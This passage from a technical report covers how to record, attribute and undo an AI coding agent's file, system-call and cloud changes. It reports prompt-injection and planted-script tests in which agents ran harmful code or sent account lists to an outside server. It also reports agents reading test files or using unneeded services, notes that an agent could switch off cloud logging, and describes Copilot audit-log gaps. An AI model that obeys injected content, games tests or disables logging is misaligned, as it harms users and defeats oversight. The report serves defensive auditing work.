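An overlay file system combines two layers into what looks like one folder. The lower layer contains the original files and is read-only. When a program changes a file, the new version goes into the upper layer, and when it deletes one, the upper layer gets a marker that hides the original. After the Python script, the upper layer would contain two new CSV files and a marker for the deleted folder, so the harness could find the write set without scanning the disk. If the user approves the changes, the harness applies them to the original folder. Otherwise it discards the upper layer.

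*NaSh* objects that other programs can't see the changes until the user commits them, and after that the user can't undo them. The paper proposes an inverse overlay, which changes the real files immediately and puts the old versions in a separate layer:

| | Overlay | Inverse overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Prices that other programs read after the script runs | The old ones | The new ones |
| Version in the separate layer | New | Old |
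| To commit | Copy the new version over the original | Delete the old version |
| To undo | Delete the new version | Copy the old version back |

The choice between an overlay and an inverse overlay depends mainly on when someone is likely to notice a mistake. If an employee reviews the agent's work the same afternoon, an overlay is safer because nothing else uses the wrong prices in the meantime. If mistakes are usually noticed days later, an inverse overlay is more useful because everyone can work with the new files, and the old ones remain available until someone deletes them or the disk fills up.

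An inverse overlay is also better for undoing specific changes. Each command has its own layer, so a user could undo the script without undoing later commands, or restore only `trade.csv`. Gyawali and colleagues suggest giving each file a version number so that the shell can warn the user if a later command has changed it. Version numbers wouldn't reveal every conflict, though. If one command installs a package and the next installs another that depends on it, undoing only the first leaves the package manager in an inconsistent state, even if the two commands changed different files.

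*NaSh* proposes a design but doesn't include measurements. Ordinary overlays are widely used, but they have practical problems with agents. Zhong and colleagues found that renaming an original file makes OverlayFS, the overlay filesystem built into Linux, copy the whole file. Keeping a separate state for each command also requires stacking more layers, which slowed OverlayFS down and made it fail at about 50 layers.

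### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues' own file system, YoloFS, works like an overlay but avoids these two problems. It covers the whole disk instead of only the project folder. The agent's commands run on the changed files, while the originals stay as they are until the user commits the changes, which the agent can't do.

YoloFS stores new file contents in a numbered collection and keeps a table that maps each changed path to the location of its current content. A journal records every change to this table, along with what the path pointed to before. Renaming a large file therefore adds only one line to the journal.

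Suppose the script empties `retail.csv` and refills it, but writes the new trade prices to a temporary file first:

| What the script does | What the journal records | What the path held before |
|---|---|---|
| Empties `retail.csv` | The path now leads to stored file 1 | The original file |
| Writes the new retail prices | Nothing, because the text goes directly into stored file 1 | – |
| Creates `trade.tmp` | The path now leads to stored file 2 | Nothing |
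| Renames `trade.tmp` to `trade.csv` | `trade.csv` now leads to stored file 2 | The original `trade.csv` |
| Deletes `old-catalogues` | One deletion for each file and folder | The originals |

After each command, YoloFS marks a snapshot in the journal. It can then find the command's net effect by comparing what each path held at the start and at the end. The temporary file isn't included because it didn't exist at either point. Right after the script's "done", the agent sees that two files were modified and one folder was deleted.

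The agent can also return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS records this as another journal entry and keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can go forward again if returning was a mistake. But a snapshot covers the whole session, so returning to the point before the script ran also undoes the agent's later file changes.

#### Did agents notice the damage?

Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly does damage, such as a program that should check code for errors but deletes source files. In some tasks the harmful code was in a readable script, while in others it was behind several layers of scripts or in a program without source code. The team ran Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS, and didn't tell the agent to look for damage.

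Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten of the eleven tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and rolled it back in eight. In the remaining three, it saw the changes but considered them normal. One script copied the source code to a deployment folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be part of deployment. Another replaced a project's settings with default values, which the agent thought was normal during an installation.

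Whether the effects seemed to fit the task mattered most. How well the script hid its code made little difference, because the agent could see the effects either way. In the retailer's case, an agent would probably question the deleted folder but might accept the rewritten price files, since the script was meant to change prices.

YoloFS held back the changes in all 11 tasks, so a user could still have rejected them. But a program answered the agent's questions, so these tests don't show whether a person would have spotted the three cases that the agent accepted. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code. A real build can change thousands of files, which makes a harmful deletion much harder to find.

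A second test used 112 simple tasks, such as copying or deleting one file, to check whether YoloFS interferes with ordinary work. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without. With YoloFS, it needed the user's input an average of 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9, because YoloFS asks about access to particular paths, while Claude Code on its own asks for approval of most shell commands. Each task involved only one operation, so the results are weak evidence of how YoloFS affects longer jobs.

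#### Speed and limits

YoloFS read and wrote a 1 GB file at speeds within 2% of ext4, a standard Linux file system. In a longer test based on real work on the Linux kernel, the only added delay was 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS took 18% longer than YoloFS.

However, the 1 GB file was already in YoloFS's own storage. When a program first opens an original file for writing, YoloFS copies the entire file. If the agent added one line to a 10 GB log file, just reading the file to copy it would take about 20 seconds at the test disk's speed. Very large files therefore need attention with YoloFS too, even though it doesn't leave them out as a shadow repository does.

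Like any overlay, YoloFS protects the original files only until the user commits. If the retailer finds the pricing mistake the day after committing, it needs another copy of the old files. The harness could save one just before the commit, which would take little extra work because the journal already lists the files that are about to change.

An employee might also edit the real `retail.csv` while the agent's version is waiting for approval. YoloFS leaves conflicts between sessions to other systems, so before committing, the harness should check whether any of the original files have changed. Otherwise the commit could overwrite the employee's work.

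### Changes that a file record misses

A shadow repository misses everything outside the project folder, such as the user's shell settings. YoloFS includes those files, but a shell command can also cause changes that don't pass through the agent's file system at all:

| What the command does | Why the file record is not enough |
|---|---|
| Copies files to another server | The other server's disk holds any files that the copy replaced |
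| Changes rows in a database | The database server writes its own files, usually outside the agent's view |
| Deletes a container's storage volume | A background service carries out the deletion |
| Stops a running program | Whatever the program held only in memory is gone |
| Adds a scheduled job | The record may include the new schedule but not what the job does later |
| Sends a web request | The effect happens on someone else's system |

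Restoring a database's files while its server is running can corrupt the database. SQLite has no server, so changes to a SQLite database show up as ordinary file changes. But one SQLite file can hold many tables, and restoring it would also undo any changes other people had made to its rows since.

*NaSh* blocks these effects by running commands without access to the network or to other programs unless the user allows it. The permission is all or nothing, so a script allowed to download one public dataset could also contact any other server. Encryption prevents the shell from reading most web requests as they leave the machine, so to describe them to the user beforehand, the paper suggests limiting scripts to a few approved tools.

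Scheduled jobs are easy to overlook. If the agent's script adds a job that deletes old price files every Sunday, the first deletion may happen days after the session ends. A recorder that tracks only the agent's own commands won't link that deletion to the session. Before declaring the repair complete, whoever is making it should check for new scheduled jobs and for programs that the agent started and left running.

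## System-call tracing and provenance graphs

A record of changed files can show that `retail.csv` has new contents, but not which program wrote them or what that program had read. System calls provide this information. To write to a disk or open a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A recorder that monitors these calls can log what every program on the machine does, including programs that the harness has no record of.

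### How Linux reports system calls

The Linux kernel includes an audit subsystem. An administrator writes rules such as "log every call by this user that opens a file", and the kernel produces a record for each match. A background program, usually auditd, saves the records.

The alternative is eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into the running kernel. Before loading each program, the kernel checks that it will finish and won't access memory improperly. The program then runs whenever a chosen event occurs, such as the start of a process, and passes a record to the recorder through a shared buffer. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses eBPF to track which processes and files an agent has influenced. Its programs run at the end of each file operation, when the result is known, so a failed write isn't mistaken for a change.

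Checking a list of running processes at intervals is a poor substitute for tracing system calls because it can miss short-lived processes. In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) tested such a recorder on processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds. It detected 18 of 30 when it checked every 20 milliseconds and none of 30 when it checked every half second.

### From the harness to a grandchild process

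A program on Linux starts another by copying itself (a fork), and the copy then loads the new program (an exec). The kernel gives each process a number and reports both steps. A recorder that is given the harness's number can therefore list the harness's child processes, their children, and so on.

Suppose the retailer's script takes the discount from `pricing.yaml` and deletes the old catalogues by starting another program, `rm`. Part of the trace might look like this:

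| Time | Process | Started by | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03:10.02 | 812, `sh` | 800, the harness | Starts `python3 reprice.py` as process 813 |
| 14:03:10.06 | 813, `python3` | 812 | Opens `pricing.yaml` for reading |
| 14:03:10.08 | 813, `python3` | 812 | Opens `retail.csv` for reading |
| 14:03:10.11 | 813, `python3` | 812 | Opens `retail.csv` for writing and empties it |
| 14:03:10.19 | 813, `python3` | 812 | Renames `trade.tmp` to `trade.csv` |
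| 14:03:10.24 | 814, `rm` | 813 | Deletes a file in `old-catalogues` |

The harness never started `rm` itself, but the chain 814, 813, 812, 800 connects the deletion to it.

The recorder has to note each process's parent when the process starts. If the shell had launched the script in the background and exited, Linux would have given process 813 a new parent, and anyone who looked up its parent later would find no link to the harness. Linux also reuses process numbers, so a record needs the start time as well as the number.

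The trace now contains the process, the path and the time, and for network connections it would include the remote address. It usually doesn't contain file contents. It shows that the script emptied `retail.csv`, which puts the file in the write set, but it has no before-image, so the retailer needs one of the stored copies described in the previous section to restore the file. An entry for opening a file to write doesn't prove that the program changed anything, so a fingerprint comparison is still useful.

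### Matching system calls to tool calls

Ancestry shows that a process belongs to the agent, but not which of the agent's tool calls started it. An early attempt to find this out came from Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*. Their recorder reads the model's responses inside the agent's process, where the encryption library has already decoded them, and collects kernel events from the agent and its descendants. It then matches the two using three clues:

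- The process descends from the agent.
- The event happened shortly after a model response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- A file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

A second language model then reads the combined record and looks for suspicious behaviour. In one test, a web page tricked an agent into sending the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server during a software build. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack.

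The recorder slowed three programming tasks by 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4%, or 2.9% on average. With only three runs per task in each condition, some of the difference could be ordinary variation in the model's response time.

Zheng and colleagues write that the three clues together "definitively establish causal relationships", which is too strong. A long-running script can keep changing files after the time window closes, and it can build file names that never appeared in a model response. Ancestry still connects those changes to the agent, but the other two clues can't link them to a particular response.

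ExecWeave is more cautious and links a command to a process only if exactly one recorded process fits. But when Wong and Chen removed the true process from the record and left one similar process, ExecWeave could link the command to the wrong one. A mistake like this could lead the retailer to undo a colleague's work, believing it was the agent's.

### AgentSpy and what the trajectory leaves out

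In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) argue that a trajectory is incomplete because its smallest unit is a single action. In one of their examples, a script uploads the user's private login keys to another server and then does its intended work. The trajectory contains one successful command, while the system-call log shows the upload program opening the key file and connecting to the server.

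AgentSpy runs the agent in a small virtual machine and records its system calls and network traffic. The study ran each of 77 tasks three times with each of three models. In one task, the agent had to find invented references in a bibliography. The trajectory lists one piece of code as a single action, but the trace shows that it connected to Crossref, a registry of publications, 35 times to look up seven titles. A trace can also rule out effects. When one of the supplied scripts failed during this task, the log showed that it had contacted no server and opened none of the task's files.

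In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed the task's tests. Two of the researchers read AgentSpy's reports on these and found activity unrelated to the task in 16, or 18%. In 8 combinations the agent used network services that the task didn't call for, in 6 it read the test files, and in 5 it explored the machine, with some overlap.

The 18% figure depends on a broad definition of "unrelated". One flagged case was a web search during the bibliography task, which seems a reasonable way to check a reference. Most of the activity described was also reading and searching, which leaves nothing on the machine to undo. The figure is good evidence that passing tests show little about what an agent did, but it doesn't measure how often agents cause damage.

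A separate security test shows why the retailer should keep the whole trace, not just the alerts. The team planted harmful scripts in 25 runs, and the agent ran them in 18. AgentSpy's rules caught 14 of those 18. In the other four, the script added an attacker's server to the project's Git settings, and no rule covered changes inside the project folder. A full trace would list the settings file among those the agent opened for writing, so someone planning a repair would at least know to check it.

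### How complete is the trace?

Bühler and colleagues say that a log taken at the boundary between the agent and the operating system includes every program started, file accessed and host contacted, but this is true only under certain conditions.

Auditd and eBPF recorders receive events through a buffer of limited size, so some events are lost if a large build produces them faster than the recorder can save them. Cui and colleagues cite earlier work on reducing event loss in audit systems, but none of AgentSpy's four experiments tests for it. A recorder should at least log how many events it lost, because an unnoticed gap could hide a deletion.

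A program can map a file into its memory and then change it with ordinary memory instructions, without making a write call. Agent-Warden monitors reads and writes, so it misses these changes. AgentSpy instead logs the opening of the file, so its log includes the file but doesn't show whether or when it changed.

An agent may cause a change through a process that does not descend from it. For example, it may ask a background service to delete a container's storage volume. AgentSpy's audit rules cover only the agent's user and process tree, so its log would include the request to the service but not the deletion.

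Agent-Warden closes part of this gap by following files. When a tracked process writes to a file, Agent-Warden marks the file, then marks any process that later reads it. In a test, an agent's script wrote a file, and an unrelated monitoring script read it later. Agent-Warden found the connection in all 30 runs with each of its two storage methods, on both computers. But it doesn't follow requests sent over network connections, which is how programs usually connect to a database server. Its file marks can also disappear when the machine restarts or runs short of memory.

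Wong and Chen point out that local evidence of a call to a remote tool server ends at the network connection. For example, when an agent changes a storage bucket's policy, the trace shows an encrypted connection to the cloud provider but not the bucket's name.

AgentSpy's log is therefore nearly complete for files that the agent's own processes open on one machine, as long as the recorder loses no events.

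### A provenance graph of the script

A trace of even a short script can run to thousands of lines. A provenance graph condenses it into things and the relations between them. The usual vocabulary is PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). W3C's *PROV-O* expresses it in a form that different systems can exchange. PROV has three main classes:

- An **entity** is a piece of data or another thing, such as one version of a file.
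- An **activity** happens over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities. One run of a script is an activity.
- An **agent**, as DCMI, a metadata organisation, puts it, "bears responsibility for an activity or the existence of an entity".

A PROV agent can be a person, an organisation or a program. The retailer, the employee and the pricing agent are all PROV agents, but only the pricing agent is an agent in the sense used in the rest of this report.

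The relations for the Python script include these:

| PROV relation | Example |
|---|---|
| `used` | The script run used `pricing.yaml` and the old `retail.csv` |
| `wasGeneratedBy` | The new `retail.csv` was generated by the script run |
| `wasDerivedFrom` | The new `retail.csv` was derived from the old one |
| `wasInvalidatedBy` | The files in `old-catalogues` were invalidated (here, deleted) by the `rm` run |
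| `wasInformedBy` | The `rm` run was informed by the script run, which gave it the folder's name |
| `wasAssociatedWith` | The script run was associated with the pricing agent |
| `wasAttributedTo` | The new `retail.csv` was attributed to the pricing agent |
| `actedOnBehalfOf` | The pricing agent acted on behalf of the retailer |

The old and new versions of `retail.csv` have to be separate entities. Otherwise the graph would show the script reading and writing the same file, and nobody could tell whether the read or the write came first. Separate entities also let a repair program attach the before-image to the old version by recording the fingerprint of the stored copy there.

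Most of these relations come directly from the trace, but `wasDerivedFrom` is an inference. The trace shows that the script opened the old file and later wrote the new one, but not whether the old prices affected the new ones.

### Adding the model's decisions

PROV has no classes for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, and each tool execution and model call as an activity. The graph links each model call to the prompt it used and the response it generated, and each tool execution to the model call that informed it. Someone who finds a bad result can follow these links back to the prompt behind it.

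The team demonstrated this on a metal 3D printer, where a model chooses settings for each layer and earlier choices affect later ones. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the demonstration shows that the graph can represent such a process, but not how well it works in daily use. Programmers have to mark each tool function they want recorded, and marking the retailer's shell tool still wouldn't reveal which files the script changed.

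*AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds the graph afterwards from ordinary tool-call logs, so nobody has to prepare the tools. The system looks for names, paths, web addresses and identifiers in each tool's response, and adds a link when one of them appears in the arguments of a later call. Weaker similarities, such as a shared value, become candidate links that a language model can refine. The graph keeps exact links, candidates and the model's edits distinct, so a repair program could rely on the exact links and leave the rest to a person.

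Wu and colleagues have hand-labelled 234 dependencies in ten logs to test the method, but they haven't reported accuracy figures yet. The method would struggle with the retailer's session, where the agent edits `pricing.yaml` and then runs `python3 reprice.py`. Exact matching misses the link between the two steps because the command doesn't mention the settings file and the reply is just "done". The system-call trace links them because it records the script opening the file.

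### Searching backward from a damaged file

Security researchers have used system-call logs since the early 2000s to find out how an intruder got into a computer. They start with a suspicious file and read the log from the newest event to the oldest. The search keeps a list of relevant objects, each with a time limit. If an event could have affected a listed object before that object's limit, the search adds the source of the event to the list, with the time of the event as its limit.

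Suppose an employee notices the wrong prices in `retail.csv` at 15:30:

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15:30 | The employee notices the problem | `retail.csv` goes on the list |
| 14:40 | A colleague edits `pricing.yaml` | Ignored, because `pricing.yaml` is not on the list |
| 14:03:10.24 | `rm` deletes a file in `old-catalogues` | Ignored |
| 14:03:10.11 | The script writes `retail.csv` | The script goes on the list |
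| 14:03:10.06 | The script reads `pricing.yaml` | `pricing.yaml` goes on the list |
| 14:03:10.02 | The harness starts the script through a shell | The shell and the harness go on the list |
| 14:01:20 | The harness writes `pricing.yaml` | A second link to the harness |

The colleague's edit at 14:40 stays out of the result, correctly, because it came too late to affect the script.

The search finds two connections to the agent, which started the script and wrote the settings the script read. If the mistake was in the settings, restoring `retail.csv` alone isn't enough, because the next run of the script will damage it again.

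A forward search follows the same links in the other direction to find everything a bad change affected. *Taser*, a recovery system described in *Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay*, does this for intrusions. It starts from objects known to be affected and uses the logged calls to find the other processes and files they influenced, so that a selective rollback can leave unrelated work alone.

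Later systems made the records easier to collect. Wong and Chen's review mentions PASS, which built provenance into the storage system, and CamFlow, which made recording across a whole machine practical and let users configure it.

### Dependency explosion

Both kinds of search have trouble with long-running processes. A trace shows what a process read and wrote, but not which input affected which output. To be safe, the search has to link each output to everything the process had already read. The number of links then grows so quickly that the result is useless, a problem known as dependency explosion.

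The harness is such a process. If the agent makes 50 edits and the harness reads four new files before each one, the last edit appears to depend on all 200 files, and the 50 edits together have 5,100 possible links to files read earlier.

Forward searches can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a scheduled backup program reads the new `retail.csv`. Agent-Warden marks the program and every file it writes afterwards. When the program exits, Agent-Warden also marks the process that started it, here the scheduler, and then marks every job the scheduler starts. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this exit rule can create false links, but they chose it so that short-lived helper processes wouldn't disappear from the record. The rule is reasonable for investigating an attack, but a repair that reversed every marked change would destroy a great deal of other people's work.

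One remedy is to divide a long run into units and link each output only to inputs from the same unit. For a web server, a unit could be one request. Unit boundaries are often hard to find in an unfamiliar program, but a harness already has suitable ones in the start and end of each tool call. Grouping each of the 50 edits with the four reads before it reduces the possible links from 5,100 to 200.

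For this to work, the trace needs the tool call's identifier, because a harness may run several calls at once and timestamps alone don't distinguish them. On Linux, the harness can start each command in its own control group, a set of processes that the kernel manages together. Child processes join the same group automatically and stay in it even if their parent exits. The recorder can then label each event with its group, and the harness's log links each group to its call. This removes the guesswork from AgentSight's and ExecWeave's matching, at least for local commands. The agent must not have the administrator rights needed to move its processes to another group.

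Splitting the run into tool calls also removes some real dependencies. If the agent reads an outdated price list in its third call and uses a figure from it in its fortieth, the dependency passes through the model's context and doesn't appear in any system call. PROV-AGENT can record the prompt that contained the price list, but the prompt for a late call may contain nearly everything the agent has read so far, so the dependency explosion returns. The tool-call labels are therefore the better guide to which files to restore, but someone still has to read the trajectory to find out where the wrong figure came from.

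## Audit logs of cloud and hosted services

When the agent changes the bucket policy, a system-call trace shows only an encrypted connection to the cloud provider, but the provider keeps an audit log of the requests it receives. The agent can't edit this log from its shell, though it could still switch some of the logging off if it had a credential with enough permissions.

### One entry, field by field

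Suppose the retailer's bucket is on Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose audit log is CloudTrail. The main fields of the entry, which AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* defines, would look like this:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `eventTime` | 14:07:32 UTC | When AWS completed the request |
| `userIdentity` | `pricing-agent`, with its access key's identifier | The credential behind the request |
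| `eventSource` and `eventName` | `s3.amazonaws.com`, `PutBucketPolicy` | The service and the operation |
| `sourceIPAddress` and `userAgent` | 192.0.2.10, AWS's Python library | Where the request came from, and through which program |
| `requestParameters` | Bucket `catalogue-images`; anyone may read its files | What the client asked for |
| `responseElements` | Empty | This operation returns no details |
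| `errorCode` | Absent | The request succeeded |
| `requestID` | `7QX2` | The number that the harness also logged |
| `readOnly` | `false` | The operation can change something |

The entry identifies the bucket, the time and the credential, and its request number matches the result of call `c-0031` in the harness's log. It contains the new policy but not the old one, because CloudTrail copies what the client sent, and the request didn't need to include the old policy.

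AWS's sample entry for a similar change, to an encryption key's policy, also has the policy text in the request (AWS's *PutKeyPolicy*). That text is enough to detect a mistake. Elastic's rule *AWS S3 Bucket Policy Added to Allow Public Access* searches these requests for a policy that allows access to everyone, so it would probably flag the agent's change, but the retailer couldn't use the rule to find out what to restore.

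### Where the old policy might be

If the harness saved the old policy before the call, the retailer can use that copy. Otherwise it has to look elsewhere.

**Configuration history** is the best place to find earlier settings. AWS Config, a separate service that the retailer must switch on beforehand, keeps this history for each resource. It has covered bucket policies since October 2016 (AWS, 2016).

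AWS Config can record continuously or once a day, and daily recording can miss the policy that was in place just before an agent changed it. If a colleague tightened a policy at 10:00 and the agent replaced it at 14:07, the daily history would contain the previous day's policy and the agent's, but not the colleague's. Restoring the previous day's policy would undo the colleague's work.

**Resource versions** help with some objects. A bucket can keep old versions of its files, but not of its own policy.

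**Infrastructure code** is a set of files that a tool such as Terraform uses to create and configure cloud resources. If the retailer manages the bucket this way, the old policy is probably in the code's Git history. But the code contains the intended policy, which may lack changes someone made by hand. Applying all of the code could also overwrite manual changes to other resources.

**Earlier audit entries** can supply the old policy because each `PutBucketPolicy` request replaces the whole policy. The last successful request before 14:07 therefore contains the full text that the agent replaced, unless someone deleted the policy in between. AWS describes a setup in which a rule responds to each `PutBucketPolicy` event by saving the policy in a database, and a second program can restore an earlier one. The rule captures only later changes, so the retailer should also save the current policy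 when it sets this up. The retailer should record `DeleteBucketPolicy` requests too, or it might restore a policy that hadn't been in force for months.

#### Rebuilding a setting from many requests

Other settings build up gradually. A firewall might have 30 rules, each from a separate request. Undoing one added rule is easy, because the retailer can remove it. To find the full set of rules at 14:00, however, a program has to start from nothing and apply every successful request since someone created the firewall. This is the fold used in event sourcing, but CloudTrail wasn't designed for it:

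- The event lookup described in *AWS CloudTrail*, a listing for a tool that lets agents search the log, goes back only 90 days. Older requests are available only if the retailer stored them.
- CloudTrail leaves out the request parameters if they exceed 100 KB. Bucket policies can't be that large, but some other requests can.
- The provider may have filled in default values that the client never sent.
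- Entries in CloudTrail's log files aren't in any specific order, according to AWS. The times in AWS's samples are in whole seconds, so the order of two requests in the same second can be uncertain.

The retailer can test the method by applying all the entries in order up to the present and comparing the result with the live settings. If they differ, something is missing from the log. A match is good evidence that the log is complete, but not proof, because a later request may have overwritten a change that the log missed.

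Google Cloud's audit log entries for changes to access permissions can include a list of what the request added and removed, so someone can reverse the change without finding the whole old policy.

### What providers log by default

| Provider | On by default | Must be switched on | Usual retention | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Management events, such as policy changes | Data events, including reads, writes and deletions of single files in a bucket | 90 days for management events; longer if the customer stores them | Request parameters and some responses, but not the files |
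| Google Cloud | Changes to settings and permissions | Most reads and writes of stored data | 400 days for changes to settings; 30 for data access | Request details, but not the files |
| Microsoft 365 | File and administrative activity; use of Copilot, Microsoft's assistant | Auditing of AI apps from other companies, at extra cost | 180 days, or 365 with an E5 licence | Mostly metadata, such as a file's name |
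| GitHub | Changes to repositories, settings and membership; actions by its Copilot agent | Streaming of Copilot requests and responses, in preview for some enterprises | 180 days; 7 for Git operations such as pushes | Metadata; streamed records include text |

The second and third columns matter most for a repair. On AWS or Google Cloud, an agent could delete a thousand files from a bucket and the default log would not record any of the deletions. Logging object-level changes would identify the files, but recovering them would still take old versions or a backup.

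Object-level reads of the retailer's bucket are also worth logging. The agent made the bucket public, and the log would show which files strangers downloaded before someone restored the policy.

GitHub's streamed records come closest to keeping content. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, they contain the body of each request or response, truncated to fit a limit of 1 MB per record. Providers have privacy reasons not to log such content everywhere. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* argues that it doesn't belong in a general log that administrators can read.

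Entries can also arrive late. CloudTrail usually delivers them within minutes but doesn't guarantee it. Its `addendum` field marks entries that came late or correct an earlier entry, and gives the reason. For Microsoft 365, Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) treats 24 hours as the standard wait. Anyone who lists an agent's changes within an hour of an incident should therefore repeat the search the next day.

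### Which agent made the request

A shared access key causes the same problem in CloudTrail as a shared account does in a database. Even a separate key for the agent doesn't distinguish one of its runs from another.

On AWS, the harness can instead assume a role, which is a set of permissions that comes with temporary credentials. It can start a new role session for each run and name it with the session identifier, such as `s-4127`, which then appears in every log entry made with those credentials. As with the database marker, the harness should set this name itself. The session name can change if the agent then assumes a second role, but a separate AWS setting, the source identity, stays the same across roles.

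Attribution is harder when an agent acts through a user's own login, because its requests use the user's permissions and usually appear under the user's name. When a user authorises a program to connect to AWS's MCP server, CloudTrail records the program's identifier and the sign-in session. AWS says later requests carry the same session identifier, so an investigator can trace them back to that authorisation. Cantina's *Who was the agent acting on behalf of* warns that each additional connector or outside app adds a point where the link to the user can be lost.

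Providers have begun to mark requests by agents more directly:

| Provider | Field or record | What it identifies | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` | A request that came through an MCP server hosted by AWS, and which server | Doesn't mark an agent that calls AWS directly |
| AWS | `sessionId` in an MCP tool-call entry | One session with the server | Isn't the harness's own identifier, so the harness has to log it |
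| GitHub | `actor_is_agent` and `agent_session_id` | An action by an agent, and its session | The second appears only if the event came from an agent session |
| Microsoft 365 | Separate record types for Copilot, registered AI apps and other AI apps | The kind of app that a person used | Doesn't identify a single run |
| Microsoft 365 | Entra Agent ID | The agent's own identity when it signs in | Applies only to agents that have one |

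AWS's two new fields, which it calls context keys, identify the route a request took, although AWS presents them as a way to tell AI-driven actions from human ones. If the retailer's agent runs AWS's command-line program from its shell, its requests look like a developer's.

The keys may also be missing from the retailer's copy of the log. They exist mainly for access rules, such as one that forbids deletions through an MCP server. In AWS's workshop exercise *CloudTrail*, readers find the MCP marker in event data. However, AWS's field reference puts context keys in `eventContext`, a field that is available only in CloudTrail Lake's event data stores, not in ordinary log files. AWS closed CloudTrail Lake to new customers on 31 May 2026. The retailer should make a test call and check what appears in its own log.

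GitHub also links code changes to agent sessions. Its cloud agent is listed as the author of its commits, with the person who assigned the task as co-author, and each commit message now contains a link to the session's logs, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). The link is useful for finding out why the agent made a change, but a commit message is ordinary text, and someone who combines several commits can delete the link.

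When a third-party agent uses an employee's GitHub token, its actions may appear under the employee's name. GitHub's log entries also include the token's identifier, which distinguishes the agent's actions from the employee's if the agent has its own token.

### Listing what one credential changed

Powerpipe, a tool for checking cloud systems, has a query that finds successful changes to bucket policies in CloudTrail. A broader version can list everything that one access key changed between 14:00 and 16:00:

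```sql
SELECT event_time, aws_region, event_source, event_name,
       request_parameters, response_elements, request_id
FROM aws_cloudtrail_log
WHERE user_identity.access_key_id = 'AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE'
  AND event_time >= '2026-09-14 14:00:00'
  AND event_time <  '2026-09-14 16:00:00'
  AND read_only IS DISTINCT FROM true
  AND error_code IS NULL
ORDER BY event_time;
```

The condition on `read_only` keeps entries where the field is absent, because CloudTrail doesn't always include it. The query also returns `response_elements` because some services report errors there instead of in `errorCode`. Without that field, a reader could mistake a failed request for a change.

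For the retailer, the result should be one row, the bucket policy. The agent made its other changes outside AWS. In a session with more cloud activity, the query could miss a good deal:

- **File-level changes.** If data events were off, there are no entries for files that the agent wrote or deleted in a bucket.
- **Other credentials.** If the agent assumed a role, its later requests used a temporary key with a different identifier. A search for `AssumeRole` entries can reveal that key. If the harness uses temporary credentials from the start, it is better to search by role session.
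- **Changes through another service.** CloudFormation, which builds resources from a template, can use a role of its own. The entry for the changed resource then names that role.
- **Delayed effects.** The agent might set a rule that deletes a bucket's files after 30 days. The query would list the new rule, but the deletions happen outside the window, and CloudTrail doesn't record them even when data events are on.
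- **Other accounts and regions**, if the retailer's stored log doesn't cover them.

The query can also return unrelated changes, because it includes those made by anyone else who used the key. If the agent worked through an MCP server, one change may produce two entries. AWS says CloudTrail captures both the tool call and the operations behind it for another of its MCP servers.

### When the provider's log is incomplete

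A correct query can't return an entry that the provider failed to write, and Microsoft has had two documented gaps of this kind.

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. Copilot produced the summary, but the audit log didn't show that it had accessed the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* calls the log "empty", but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) more precisely describes information missing from the audit events. An investigator could therefore have found an entry for the conversation and wrongly concluded that it involved no file.

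Microsoft rated the problem "important" and told Korman that a full fix would be out on 17 August. It didn't assign a public vulnerability number and told him it had no plans to inform customers. The heise online article *AI assistant* reports that the security researcher Michael Bargury had shown the gap at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, so it was at least a year old by then.

Korman argues that any organisation using Copilot before the fix probably has an incorrect log. He found the gap by accident, so it could happen in normal use, but he doesn't report how often it did. During a repair, nobody can use such a log to rule out that confidential text left the company.

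The second gap involved changes to an agent's settings. In August 2025, Datadog's researchers changed several settings of a test agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Microsoft's documentation listed these changes as logged by default, but four kinds left no entry even after 24 hours. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, switched off its conversation log and published the altered agent. An outsider could then have extracted the agent's data, and neither the changes nor the conversations would have appeared in the logs.

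Microsoft reproduced the problem and fixed it by early October. In November, Datadog Security Labs found that two of the four events were missing again. Microsoft prepared another fix for January 2026, after which one of the two sometimes appeared. In March, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault.

These changes were made to an agent rather than by one, but the same kind of fault could hide an agent's own actions. The entries disappeared again after a successful fix, so testing the logging only at setup isn't enough. The retailer should regularly make a harmless change of each important kind, wait a day, and check that the entry appears with the object's name.

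## Agent tracing standards and joining records across systems

The retailer's records of one session are spread across the harness's log, the system-call trace, the database's change stream and the cloud provider's audit log, which all use different identifiers. Engineers developed distributed tracing to solve a similar problem when single requests began to pass through many programs. Several coding agents can now produce traces of their runs.

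### Spans, traces and context

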